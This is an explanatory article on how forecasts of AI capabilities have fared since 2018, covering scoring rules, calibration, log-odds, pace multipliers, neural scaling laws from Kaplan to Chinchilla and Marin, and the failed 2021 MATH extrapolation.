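# How well forecasts of AI capabilities have held up, 2018 to 2026

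## What a capability forecast is and how it is scored

A capability forecast is a dated, checkable statement about what AI systems will be able to do, for example that by the end of next year the best model will solve half the problems on a particular mathematics test. Researchers, forecasters and AI companies have published many of these since 2018. Some forecasts extend curves that researchers fitted to the performance of earlier models. Others come from surveys of scientists, tournaments with prize money, written scenarios, or public statements by company heads. Many of the target dates have passed, so those forecasts can be compared with what later models did.

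A fair comparison needs a way to decide what happened and a way to grade the probability the forecaster gave it. Most of the grading methods are older than modern AI. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces them to meteorology in the 1950s and describes their later adoption by economists and psychologists.

### What makes a forecast checkable

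To be checkable, a prediction must name a quantity, a date and a resolution rule, which is a procedure fixed in advance for deciding the outcome. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for old long-range forecasts to grade and found that many lacked at least one of these. A 1980 forecast of 6.35 billion people in the world in 2000 is easy to judge, but a 1964 forecast of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000 is hard to judge because a chess program might or might not count. Precisely worded forecasts can also be hard to judge. A 1967 forecast gave a figure for the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but the two available sources disagreed, and one counted only from age 15.

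Most AI forecasts take their quantity from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which developers score models. Four benchmarks recur in the forecasting record:

- **MATH** consists of 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, each with a final answer that a program can check. When Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, introduced it, language models scored between 3.0% and 6.9%. On a sample of 20 problems, a student who disliked mathematics got 40% and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%.
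- **MMLU** (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects.
- **SWE-bench Verified** tests whether a model can fix real software problems. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented it as a subset of an older benchmark that human reviewers had checked. It has 500 tasks, taken from 12 open-source projects in the Python programming language.
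- **FrontierMath** contains 338 original problems at research level. A typical one takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. The research group Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, divides it into a base set of 295 problems (Tiers 1–3) and 43 harder ones (Tier 4).

A forecast of a benchmark score should specify the benchmark's version. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that a new version released in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems, so a 2025 forecast of "the FrontierMath score" needs a rule about which version counts. The forecast should also specify the set of tasks and the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and feeds it the task. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page warns of a significant scaffold upgrade in February 2026, and Epoch runs 484 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The recorded result can also change after forecasts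 are graded. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* first gave 66.3% as the year's result on OSWorld, a test of operating a computer, and later corrected it to 72.6%, which reduced the error of a 72% forecast from 5.7 percentage points to 0.6.

A precise question can be easy to settle and still measure the wrong thing. The *AI 2027* forecasters had predicted how prominent AI would be in the public mind and tied this to one opinion survey. The survey results hardly changed. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they called this their biggest predictive error and wondered whether a different measure would have been better, because AI seemed to them much more prominent than a year earlier.

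A forecast can be checked if it specifies a quantity, a date and a rule for judging the outcome, but grading it also requires knowing how confident the forecaster was. Someone whose predictions come true half the time has done well if they gave each one a 50% chance, but poorly if they gave each one 90%. Muehlhauser found that most long-range forecasting exercises either gave no confidence levels or used words like "likely", which readers take to mean very different probabilities.

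### Bias and overconfidence

A forecaster can be biased, overconfident, or both. Bias is a consistent error in one direction, predicting either slower or faster progress than actually occurs. Overconfidence means giving ranges that are too narrow, or probabilities that are too extreme, for how often the forecaster is right. Underconfidence is the reverse.

Ines and Karl are two invented forecasters. In January, the best score on each of five benchmarks is 30%. For each benchmark, they both give a median forecast for the best score in December, a range they think has an 80% chance of containing that score, and the probability that it will reach 50%.

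| Benchmark | December score | Ines: median (range) | Ines: chance of 50% | Karl: median (range) | Karl: chance of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 63% | 47 (32–62) | 40% | 55 (51–59) | 95% |
| B | 60% | 47 (32–62) | 40% | 55 (51–59) | 95% |
| C | 51% | 47 (32–62) | 40% | 45 (41–49) | 5% |
| D | 53% | 47 (32–62) | 40% | 55 (51–59) | 95% |
| E | 38% | 47 (32–62) | 40% | 55 (51–59) | 95% |

The December scores average 53%. Ines's medians average 47%, so she was 6 points too slow. Karl's average 53%, so he had no bias at all. To see how honest their ranges were, one computes the coverage, the share of results that fell inside them:

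$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\,l_i \le x_i \le u_i\,]$$

Here $x_i$ is the result, $l_i$ and $u_i$ are the ends of the range, and the bracket equals 1 if the result lies inside the range and 0 if not. Ines's ranges contained four of the five results, or 80%, which is the coverage she had stated, so she is not overconfident, though she is biased. Karl's ranges contained only the result for benchmark D, a coverage of 20%, so he is overconfident, though he is not biased.

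Forecasts given as full probability distributions allow a finer test. For each question, the forecaster calculates the share of the forecast probability that lay below the actual result. If the forecasts are good, these shares spread evenly between 0 and 1 over many questions. Shares that bunch near 1 suggest the forecasts were too slow, and shares that bunch at both ends suggest overconfidence. In 2023 Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, published such an analysis of AI forecasts it had commissioned from the forecasting website Metaculus. No bias appeared across all questions together, because the forecasts had been too slow on benchmarks and too fast on computing power and numbers of research papers, and these errors cancelled out.

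### Scoring probabilities

For yes/no questions the most common measure is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$ (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), averaged over the questions:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better. A perfect forecaster gets 0, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. The main alternative is the logarithmic score, which looks only at the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

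$$\text{Log} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\,y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\,\big]$$

Lower scores are again better in this form, though Waghmare and Ziegel warn that the literature uses both sign conventions. The website Good Judgment Open grades its forecasters with the Brier score, and Metaculus uses a logarithmic score.

Both rules reward honesty, which is the property that statisticians call strictly proper. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability $q$ but announces $p$. The Brier penalty that she should expect is

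$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = q(1-q) + (p-q)^2$$

The forecaster cannot change the first term on the right. The second is smallest when $p = q$, so reporting a probability other than the one she believes can only worsen her expected score. A simple count of right and wrong calls lacks this property. As *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains, the count depends only on which side of 50% a forecast fell, so it treats 51% and 99% alike.

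The logarithmic score penalises confident errors more heavily than the Brier score does. If an event has a true probability of 2% and two people forecast 0.1% and 3.9%, both are off by 1.9 percentage points, and the Brier score penalises them equally on average. The logarithmic score penalises the 0.1% forecast about seven times as much as the 3.9% forecast on average, and it gives an infinite penalty to a forecast of zero for something that then happens. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) makes the same comparison for rare events and concludes that the Brier score may suit cases where overconfidence is less dangerous. It is hard to assume that overconfidence is less dangerous in forecasts of sudden jumps in AI capability.

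Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. To measure it, one sorts the forecasts into groups by stated probability. If group $k$ has $n_k$ forecasts at probability $p_k$, and a share $o_k$ of those events happened, then

$$\text{calibration error} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k\,(p_k - o_k)^2$$

Ines and Karl forecast whether each of the five benchmarks would reach 50%. All but benchmark E did.

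| Measure | Ines | Karl | Someone who always says 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average result minus median forecast | +6 points | 0 points | – |
| Coverage of 80% ranges | 80% | 20% | – |
| Brier score | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| Logarithmic score | 0.84 | 1.23 | 0.69 |
| Calibration error | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.09 |

Ines said 40% five times and the event happened 80% of the time, so her calibration error is $(0.4-0.8)^2 = 0.16$. Three of Karl's four 95% forecasts came true, and the one event he gave a 5% chance also happened, so his calibration error is $\tfrac{4}{5}(0.95-0.75)^2 + \tfrac{1}{5}(0.05-1)^2 = 0.21$. Their Brier scores are close, but Karl's logarithmic score is much worse because two of his five forecasts were extreme and wrong.

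The right correction depends on which fault a forecaster has, and none of these three scores shows which it is. If Ines had moved her medians up by 6 points and kept her ranges equally wide, her probability for reaching 50% would have risen to about 60% (assuming a bell-shaped distribution) and her Brier score would have improved to 0.20. Karl would gain nothing by shifting his medians, but if he had kept them and made his ranges as wide as hers, his 95% probability would have fallen to roughly two in three and his Brier score would have been 0.24. With only five questions, luck could produce any of these numbers.

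### From percentage points to months

A forecaster who predicted a benchmark score of 20% when the actual score was 40% missed by 20 percentage points. That difference is a poor measure of how early or late the forecast was, which is what most people want to know. It is also an uneven measure of progress, because benchmark scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve. They rise slowly near 0%, quickly in the middle and slowly again near 100%, where the benchmark reaches saturation and no longer distinguishes between models. A miss of 3 points near either end may represent as much progress as a miss of 15 points in the middle.

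Log-odds largely correct for this. The odds of a score $p$ are the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, and the log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio:

$$L(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Raising a score from 2% to 4% raises the odds from 0.020 to 0.042, a factor of 2.04. Raising it from 10% to 20% raises the odds from 0.111 to 0.25, a factor of 2.25. Both steps roughly double the odds, although one is 2 points and the other is 10. A step from 10% to 12% multiplies the odds by only 1.23. The scale is symmetric around 50%, so going from 96% to 98% also roughly doubles the odds. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, says that failing to appreciate this relationship between scores and odds was one reason his forecasts from early and mid-2025 were too slow.

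On an S-curve of the standard (logistic) shape, log-odds rise in a straight line over time, and this makes the conversion to months simple. Suppose a benchmark stands at 10% in January, a forecaster expects 20% by December, twelve months of progress, and the actual score is 40%. The forecast implied a rise of 0.81 in log-odds. The actual rise was 1.79, or 2.2 times as fast. "How early?" then has two answers:

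- At the actual speed, the score passed 20% after about 5.4 months, so the predicted level arrived 6.6 months early.
- At the forecast speed, a score of 40% would have taken 26.5 months, so December's models were 14.5 months ahead of the forecaster's path.

A forecast's error in years can be measured at the score it predicted or at the score models actually reached. Both measures are correct, so a writer who wants a dramatic figure can pick the larger one. Todd's example uses the second. As a member of a forecasting panel in 2025, he predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. By September 2026 the best score was 94%, which he describes as more than three years early. Measured at 32%, the forecast was off by at least a year, since models had already reached 40% at the end of 2025.

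Log-odds also have limits, because they treat 0% and 100% as the true floor and ceiling. On a multiple-choice test with four options, guessing earns 25%, so differences between scores below that level mean nothing. If some tasks are faulty, 100% may be out of reach. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports material faults in 59.4% of 138 hard problems from that benchmark.

The ratio of 2.2 in the example is a pace multiplier, the actual speed of progress divided by the forecast speed. A multiplier below 1 means progress was slower than forecast. The AI Futures Project uses it to grade *AI 2027*, the scenario it published in April 2025. The method is to write down a detailed forecast, wait, check whether events are roughly following it and, if so, at what relative speed, and then stretch or shrink the rest of the forecast to match. An event that the scenario places $n$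 months after its start should arrive after $n/m$ months, where $m$ is the multiplier. For example, the beginning of 2027 is about 21 months after publication, so at a pace of 0.65 the events forecast for then would come after 32 months, in December 2027.

The multiplier reduces a whole scenario to one number, which depends heavily on how it is calculated. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) got 58% to 66% by averaging over categories of prediction. Across the individual predictions, the mean was 75% and the median 84%. These were higher because 7 of the 15 predictions concerned compute, the number of arithmetic operations available to train or run models, which had grown nearly on schedule. The organisation's August estimate was 70–90%, but it had dropped some older predictions by then, so this estimate is not quite comparable with the earlier ones. The choice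 of quantity matters just as much. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much AI was speeding up AI progress and, on that measure, put reality five months ahead of the scenario. A multiplier also assumes that the scenario's path has the right shape, so last year's ratio is a poor guide to next year if progress speeds up or stalls.

### Baseline forecasts

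A good score may mean only that the questions were easy. Anyone can be perfectly calibrated about coin tosses, and Muehlhauser points out that forecasters of sport or weather may beat forecasters of rare disasters simply because they have more data to work from. The usual remedy is a baseline forecast, a mechanical rule that a forecaster should be able to beat on the same questions. The comparison takes the form of a skill score:

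$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{Brier}_{\text{forecaster}}}{\text{Brier}_{\text{baseline}}}$$

A positive number means that the forecaster did better than the rule. Weather researchers commonly use the long-run frequency of the event as the baseline, as in *Forecasting threshold exceedance of atmospheric variables at a specific location* (2026). That works for rain, but a first-time event, such as a model reaching 90% on a new benchmark, has no long-run frequency. The simplest substitute is to assign 50% to every yes/no question, or equal probability across the whole range of possible values for a numerical one. Ines has a skill of −0.28 against the 50% rule and Karl has −0.45, so both did worse than if they had answered 50% every time.

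"No change" is a nearly useless baseline for AI benchmarks because scores almost always rise, though it works well for quantities that drift, such as exchange rates. On the five invented benchmarks, someone certain that the scores would stay at 30% would get a Brier score of 0.80. "The trend continues" is much harder to beat and is the most informative baseline for judging whether expert opinion adds anything, but it requires a choice of scale. If the scores had risen from 10% to 30% in the previous year, the same rise in points would take them to 50%, while the same rise in log-odds would take them to 62%. Whoever sets the baseline has to choose the scale and the period of past data before the results are in.

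### Limits of a scorecard

Scores like these assume that the questions are separate tests of the forecaster, and with AI they seldom are. One improved training method can raise results in mathematics, programming and science within the same few months, and everyone who failed to foresee it then misses on all of them together. Todd traces much of his error to a single judgement: in early 2025 he was unsure whether a recent speed-up would last, and often set his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. Statisticians express the problem as an effective number of questions. If $N$ questions have an average correlation $\rho$ between their errors, they carry about as much information as

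$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Twenty questions with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about two. A forecaster who was too slow on eighteen out of twenty AI benchmarks in one year may thus have made one mistake, and the record gives only weak grounds for expecting the same mistake next year.

Selective citation can also distort the record. Muehlhauser complains that people who believe in long-range forecasting tend to cite a few old predictions that look prescient, while sceptics cite a few that failed badly. So many people have made claims about AI that both groups can easily find examples. Fixing the list of forecasts before the outcomes are known, and then grading all of them, guards against this. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, does this with the predictions at the end of each edition. It counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses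 among the 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025. The forecasters are grading their own work, and a tally of hits cannot show calibration, but the record does include the misses.

Most of the longest forecasts have not come due. The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked experts for predictions up to 25 years ahead, and when he published his results in 2005, only a few of the ten-year questions and none of the 25-year ones had resolved. The delay also distorts the record of AI forecasts. A question such as "Will an AI system do this by 2040?" resolves as "yes" as soon as a system does it, but cannot resolve as "no" until 2040. Any count taken before then includes the events that came early and leaves out those that are running late. As of late 2026, the only error that can be shown in a forecast of 2040 is that it was too slow.

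## Scaling laws that predicted training loss

Forecasts of training loss can be checked within months, and some of the best have missed by less than 1%. Training loss is a model's average error in predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text, measured by the logarithmic score. At a loss of 2.0, the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the right tokens is about 14%. A developer who can predict a large run's loss from small, cheap models can decide whether the run is worth its cost, and can notice early if it is going wrong. Developers usually make these predictions with a scaling law, a fitted formula that relates loss to model size, the amount of training text or compute.

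### The power laws of 2020

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. Loss followed a simple curve in each of three quantities, as long as the other two were not holding it back:

$$L(N)=\left(\frac{8.8\times10^{13}}{N}\right)^{0.076}\qquad L(D)=\left(\frac{5.4\times10^{13}}{D}\right)^{0.095}\qquad L(C)=\left(\frac{3.1\times10^{8}}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

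Here $N$ is the number of parameters (excluding those that store the vocabulary), $D$ is the number of tokens and $C$ is compute in petaflop/s-days, each of which is $8.64\times10^{19}$ operations. These are power laws, so multiplying the input by a given factor always cuts the loss by the same percentage. Ten times the parameters cut it by 16%, ten times the data by 20% and ten times the compute by 11%. Each law is a straight line on logarithmic axes, so applying it to larger models only requires extending the line. The large constants depend on how the text is split into tokens and have no meaning of their own.

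The compute law assumes that the developer divides compute well between model size and training data. Training takes roughly $6ND$ operations, so with fixed compute, a larger model must be trained on less text. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows as $C^{0.73}$ and the best amount of data as only $C^{0.27}$. A developer with ten times the compute should therefore make the model more than five times as large but use less than twice as much text.

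They also calculated where their laws had to fail. If data grows that slowly, the loss can fall only as about $C^{-0.03}$ under the data law, but it falls as $C^{-0.05}$ under the compute law, so the compute law eventually predicts a lower loss than the data law allows. The two laws meet at about $10^4$ petaflop/s-days, $10^{12}$ parameters and $10^{12}$ tokens, at a loss of 1.7, though Kaplan and colleagues put the uncertainty at a factor of ten in either direction. They expected the laws to break down at or before that point, and conjectured that it might be where a model has learned all the reliable information in text.

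### Chinchilla's correction

The next large models mostly grew in size. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher 280 billion and Megatron-Turing NLG 530 billion, yet developers trained all three on roughly 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, the largest with 16 billion parameters, and concluded that size and data should grow in equal proportion. One of their three methods fitted this formula:

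$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}=1.69+\frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}}+\frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

The constant $E$ is the loss that even an ideal model would have, because nobody can fully predict what comes next in a text. The other two terms are penalties for a limited model and for limited training data. To test their conclusion, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a new model, Chinchilla, with the same compute as Gopher, a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. The formula gives:

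| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Floor, $E$ | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Penalty for limited size | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Penalty for limited data | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Gopher's limited training data adds about five times as much to its predicted loss as its limited size does. Shrinking the model raises the predicted loss by 0.03, but the extra training text lowers it by 0.09.

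The smaller model, Chinchilla, did outperform Gopher. Hoffmann and colleagues report that it predicted text better on every part of the Pile, a large collection of test texts. It scored 67.6% on MMLU against Gopher's 60.0%, and 65.1% against 54.4% on BIG-bench, a set of 62 varied tasks. Chinchilla's much larger training set was more likely to include some of the test passages, so the researchers put more weight on the two benchmarks than on the Pile. They also had only two comparable runs at that scale, which were enough to confirm the ranking but too few to show much about the exact shape of the curve.

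The constants turned out to need repair. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, partly reconstructed the data behind the formula and fitted it again. The original fitting program had stopped before reaching the best answer, and rounding the published constants had added further error. The new fit was:

$$L(N,D)=1.8172+\frac{482.01}{N^{0.3478}}+\frac{2085.43}{D^{0.3658}}$$

For Chinchilla's compute budget, the original constants imply an optimal model of about 32 billion parameters trained on 3 trillion tokens, which contradicts the other two methods and differs from the model DeepMind built. The new constants imply about 73 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, close to the real Chinchilla. They still predict a lower loss for Chinchilla (1.97) than for Gopher (2.00), but the gap is about half as large as in the first fit.

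Besiroglu and colleagues also found that the stated uncertainty was far too small. For the exponent that links the best model size to compute, Hoffmann and colleagues had given an 80% range of 0.454 to 0.455 from this method, while their simplest method gave 0.488 to 0.502. These ranges do not overlap, so they cannot both be right. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such narrow ranges would require more than 600,000 training runs, while DeepMind probably had fewer than 500. The forecast was clearly overconfident, but its central advice was sound. In 2025, *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* changed the original analysis in several ways and reached much the same advice.

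The advice is often shortened to "20 tokens per parameter". *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio only minimises training loss for a fixed training budget. Developers now train smaller models on far more text, because smaller models are cheaper to run.

### Why the loss curve hid the mistake

Part of the error in the 2020 advice came from the learning rate, the size of the adjustments made to a model during training. Developers usually lower it towards the end of a run, which reduces the loss. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for all their models and measured some losses partway through, before the learning rate had fallen. Hoffmann and colleagues argue that these measurements made short runs look worse than they were and led to advice that favoured larger models.

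The way Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters could also explain their result, without any fault in the training. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) assumed the Chinchilla formula was correct and used it to simulate 20 models of the sizes that Kaplan and colleagues had studied. When they left out the parameters that store the vocabulary, as Kaplan and colleagues had done, and fitted a power law, they got an exponent close to 0.73. The omission matters little in a large model, but in a model with about 10 million other parameters, the vocabulary parameters make up half the total. As a result, an exponent measured on such small models was wrong for large ones.

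Nobody could have seen from the loss curve that these models were too large for their training data, because loss depends only weakly on how a developer divides compute between the two. Kaplan and colleagues had calculated that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the ideal size needs at most 20% more compute to reach the same loss. Gopher was further from the ideal. A well-proportioned model could have matched its loss with about a quarter of the compute according to the original Chinchilla constants, or about half according to the corrected ones. Yet Gopher's predicted loss was only 1 to 3% above Chinchilla's. The losses of a series of oversized models still fall along a smooth curve, slightly above the best one. Extending that curve correctly predicts the loss of the next oversized model, but doesn't show that dividing the compute differently would lower it.

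The correction also removed most of the reason to expect the scaling laws to break down at $10^4$ petaflop/s-days. If data grows as $C^{0.5}$, the 2020 data law allows loss to fall as about $C^{-0.048}$, almost as fast as the compute law predicts, so the two laws cross at a far larger amount of compute. Kaplan and colleagues reasoned correctly from their fits, but the limit they found came mostly from the faulty allocation of compute between model size and data.

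### Forecasts registered in advance

Forecasts that developers made before they knew the result are better evidence than formulas fitted to finished runs, which can match those runs without predicting anything. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two such forecasts, one of them for GPT-4's final loss. OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor, $L(C)=aC^b+c$, to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the prediction shortly after the run began, without using partial results, and measured the loss on internal code that was not in the training data. The final loss fell almost exactly on the predicted curve, although OpenAI shows this only on a graph and publishes no error figure.

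The other forecast concerned HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. OpenAI fitted a curve to models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute:

$$-\,\text{average}\,\big[\ln(\text{pass rate})\big]=\alpha\,C^{-k}$$

The method uses the logarithm of the pass rate, which is the share of attempts at a problem that succeed. Zero has no logarithm, so the method works only for problems that even the small models sometimes solve. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. Its graph shows a very accurate forecast for the third-easiest group. OpenAI describes the forecasts for the other groups as nearly as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

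More recent tests come from Marin, an open project that publishes its training runs as they happen. The final model in its Delphi series has 25 billion parameters and was trained on 600 billion tokens. A registered forecast came within 0.2% of that model's final loss using 1/300 of the compute of the training run, according to *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the description page of a smaller model in the series. In spring 2026, the team registered a predicted loss of 2.252 for a 129-billion-parameter model before training it. The actual loss was slightly lower, according to Backlist's *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (2026), and Hall's *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (2026) puts the error at under 1%.

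Errors this small are less impressive than they sound, because loss falls slowly as compute increases. At Chinchilla's scale, lowering the loss by 1% takes roughly twice the compute, and lowering it by 0.2% takes 11 to 15% more compute, depending on the set of constants used. In terms of compute, the Delphi forecast was still very good, but a loss error of nearly 1% would be substantial.

Marin's largest test so far is a model of 535 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active for any one token. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced a public forecast of the model's score on Paloma, a benchmark of how well a model predicts text from many sources. In early September, Hall described the run as matching predictions "almost boringly well". The run finished its 18 trillion tokens on 5 November. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*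 (Dial, 2026) records an update to the data mix, a second data phase and two increases in the length of text the model handles at once. Such changes complicate the test because each can affect the loss independently of scale.

### Reinforcement learning

Since late 2024 developers have spent a growing share of compute on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to successful answers. Performance here is usually a pass rate, which cannot exceed 100%, so a power law with no upper limit is a poor fit. Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted an S-shaped curve instead:

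$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R_0$ is the pass rate at the start, $A$ is the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half the total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. Suppose a model starts at 20%, its ceiling is 60% and $B$ is 1. It reaches 40% at $C_{\text{mid}}$, 52% at four times that compute and only 56% at nine times, so most of the later compute adds very little to the pass rate.

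Khatri and colleagues developed the method using more than 400,000 hours of processor time, then tested it on a single run of 100,000 hours. The curve they fitted to the run's early stages closely matched its final result. This was a shorter extrapolation than the GPT-4 forecast, because they extended the curve of one run rather than predicting a large model's results from small ones. They also found that training methods have different performance ceilings, so a developer who compares only the early stages could choose a method that leads at first but finishes behind.

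The ceiling is hard to estimate from early data because the curve usually flattens only beyond the compute that most researchers can afford, according to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026). The paper compared the S-curve with a simpler rule in which each doubling of compute adds the same amount to the score. Both fitted the observed part of the runs almost perfectly, but only the S-curve has a ceiling, so a good fit does not show where progress will stop. Forecasts up to twice the fitted compute were highly reliable in mathematics but varied more in coding and planning, where training is noisier. The loss forecasts extrapolated much further, by factors of 300 to 10,000.

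### A fixed recipe, and no word on abilities

All of these forecasts assume that the developer keeps the same recipe, meaning the same kind of network, data and training method. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the power law a "local empirical model" because different experimental conditions give different slopes. Hall credits Marin's 129-billion-parameter design with a theoretical 6.7-fold speed-up over the Delphi recipe, or 3.6-fold on the team's actual hardware. Extending the Delphi curve would have underestimated progress for the same compute, although the curve itself was accurate to 0.2%. A scaling law cannot forecast better methods, so predicting what the best model will do in three years also requires a separate estimate of how fast methods will improve.

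Even within one training recipe, forecasts become less certain the further they extrapolate. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) shows that a small error in the exponent widens the forecast range each time compute is multiplied, and estimating the loss floor adds more uncertainty. The simple form of the Chinchilla formula is also an approximation. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) tested fits on a held-out 1.7-billion-parameter model and found that the effects of model size and data do not separate cleanly into two terms. In *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz* (2026), a fitted Chinchilla law predicted too high a loss at the largest held-out size, about a billion parameters. Careful work can reduce such errors. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites an earlier survey that found published estimates hard to reproduce and fits from small models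 unreliable, but it obtained usable laws from models of a few million parameters by tuning each one rigorously.

A precise forecast of loss also doesn't establish what the model will be able to do. Kaplan and colleagues warned in 2020 that smooth improvement in loss might hide abrupt changes in ability. OpenAI gives the example of Hindsight Neglect, a task in which the model must judge whether a bet was wise and can be misled by how the bet turned out. Larger models had done worse on it than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend, and nothing in the loss curve indicated that this would happen. Predicting benchmark scores from loss takes another step, which adds its own errors, particularly on multiple-choice tests. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) attributes the difficulty on those tests to the probability that models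 assign to wrong options.

Published forecasts probably make the method look more accurate than it is. OpenAI revealed its GPT-4 forecasts together with the results, and a company whose forecast fails has little reason to publish it, especially if it then changes the training recipe and starts again. Marin addresses this problem by posting its forecasts before each run, but it covers only a handful of models from one team. Most of these forecasts are also single numbers without a range, so nobody can check whether the forecasters judged their own uncertainty well. The main exception is Hoffmann and colleagues, who gave ranges for their exponents, but one of those ranges was far too narrow for the number of runs it was based on.

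## Predicting benchmark scores from compute and past scores

Developers can predict a model's training loss closely, but most people would rather know which problems it will solve. One way to predict this is to fit a curve to the benchmark scores of existing models and extend it to larger or later ones. In March 2021 Hendrycks and colleagues did this for MATH, their benchmark of high-school competition problems, and estimated that a model would need about $10^{35}$ parameters to solve 40% of it. In June 2022 a Google model solved 50.3% with 540 billion parameters, which is fewer than the estimate by a factor of more than $10^{23}$.

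### The MATH extrapolation

The estimate came from four versions of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. The smallest, with 0.1 billion parameters, solved 5.4% of the problems, and the largest, with 1.5 billion, solved 6.9%. Hendrycks and colleagues assumed that each tenfold increase in parameters would keep adding the same number of percentage points. A line through those two models reproduces their figure:

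$$\frac{6.9-5.4}{\log_{10}15}\approx1.28\ \text{points per tenfold increase}$$

$$\frac{40-6.9}{1.28}\approx26\ \text{tenfold increases}\qquad 1.5\times10^{9}\times10^{26}\approx10^{35}$$

Part of the error comes from extrapolating in percentage points rather than log-odds. In log-odds, a line through the same two models reaches 40% at about $10^{19}$ parameters. This removes 16 of the 23 orders of magnitude of error, but the predicted size is still about 20 million times that of the Google model.

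The rest of the error came from changes in method. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) introduced Minerva, a model made by further training PaLM, Google's general-purpose language model, on mathematical text.

| Model, all with 540 billion parameters | Score on MATH |
|---|---|
| PaLM | 8.8% |
| Minerva, one answer per problem | 33.6% |
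| Minerva, most common of 64 answers | 50.3% |

The 2021 trend line predicts a score of about 10% for a model of PaLM's size, and PaLM scored slightly below that. The comparison is rough, because the GPT-2 models had trained on mathematics exercises and MATH's training problems, while PaLM was given only four worked examples. Still, increasing model size alone improved scores about as little as Hendrycks and colleagues had expected.

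Most of the gain came from the training data. Minerva's extra training set held 38.5 billion tokens, nearly all from scientific preprints and web pages containing formulas. Even the 8-billion-parameter version scored 14.1%, well above a PaLM model more than 60 times its size. Majority voting, which takes the most common of a model's sampled answers, added another 17 points without further training. It works because a model can go wrong in many ways, so its wrong answers tend to differ and the most common answer is often correct.

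Minerva also wrote out its working before each answer. When Hendrycks and colleagues tried this with GPT-2, the score fell from 6.9% to 5.3%, probably because an early mistake made the later steps wrong. They expected written solutions to help once models made fewer mistakes, but a curve fitted to models that did worse when they wrote out their working could not account for that benefit.

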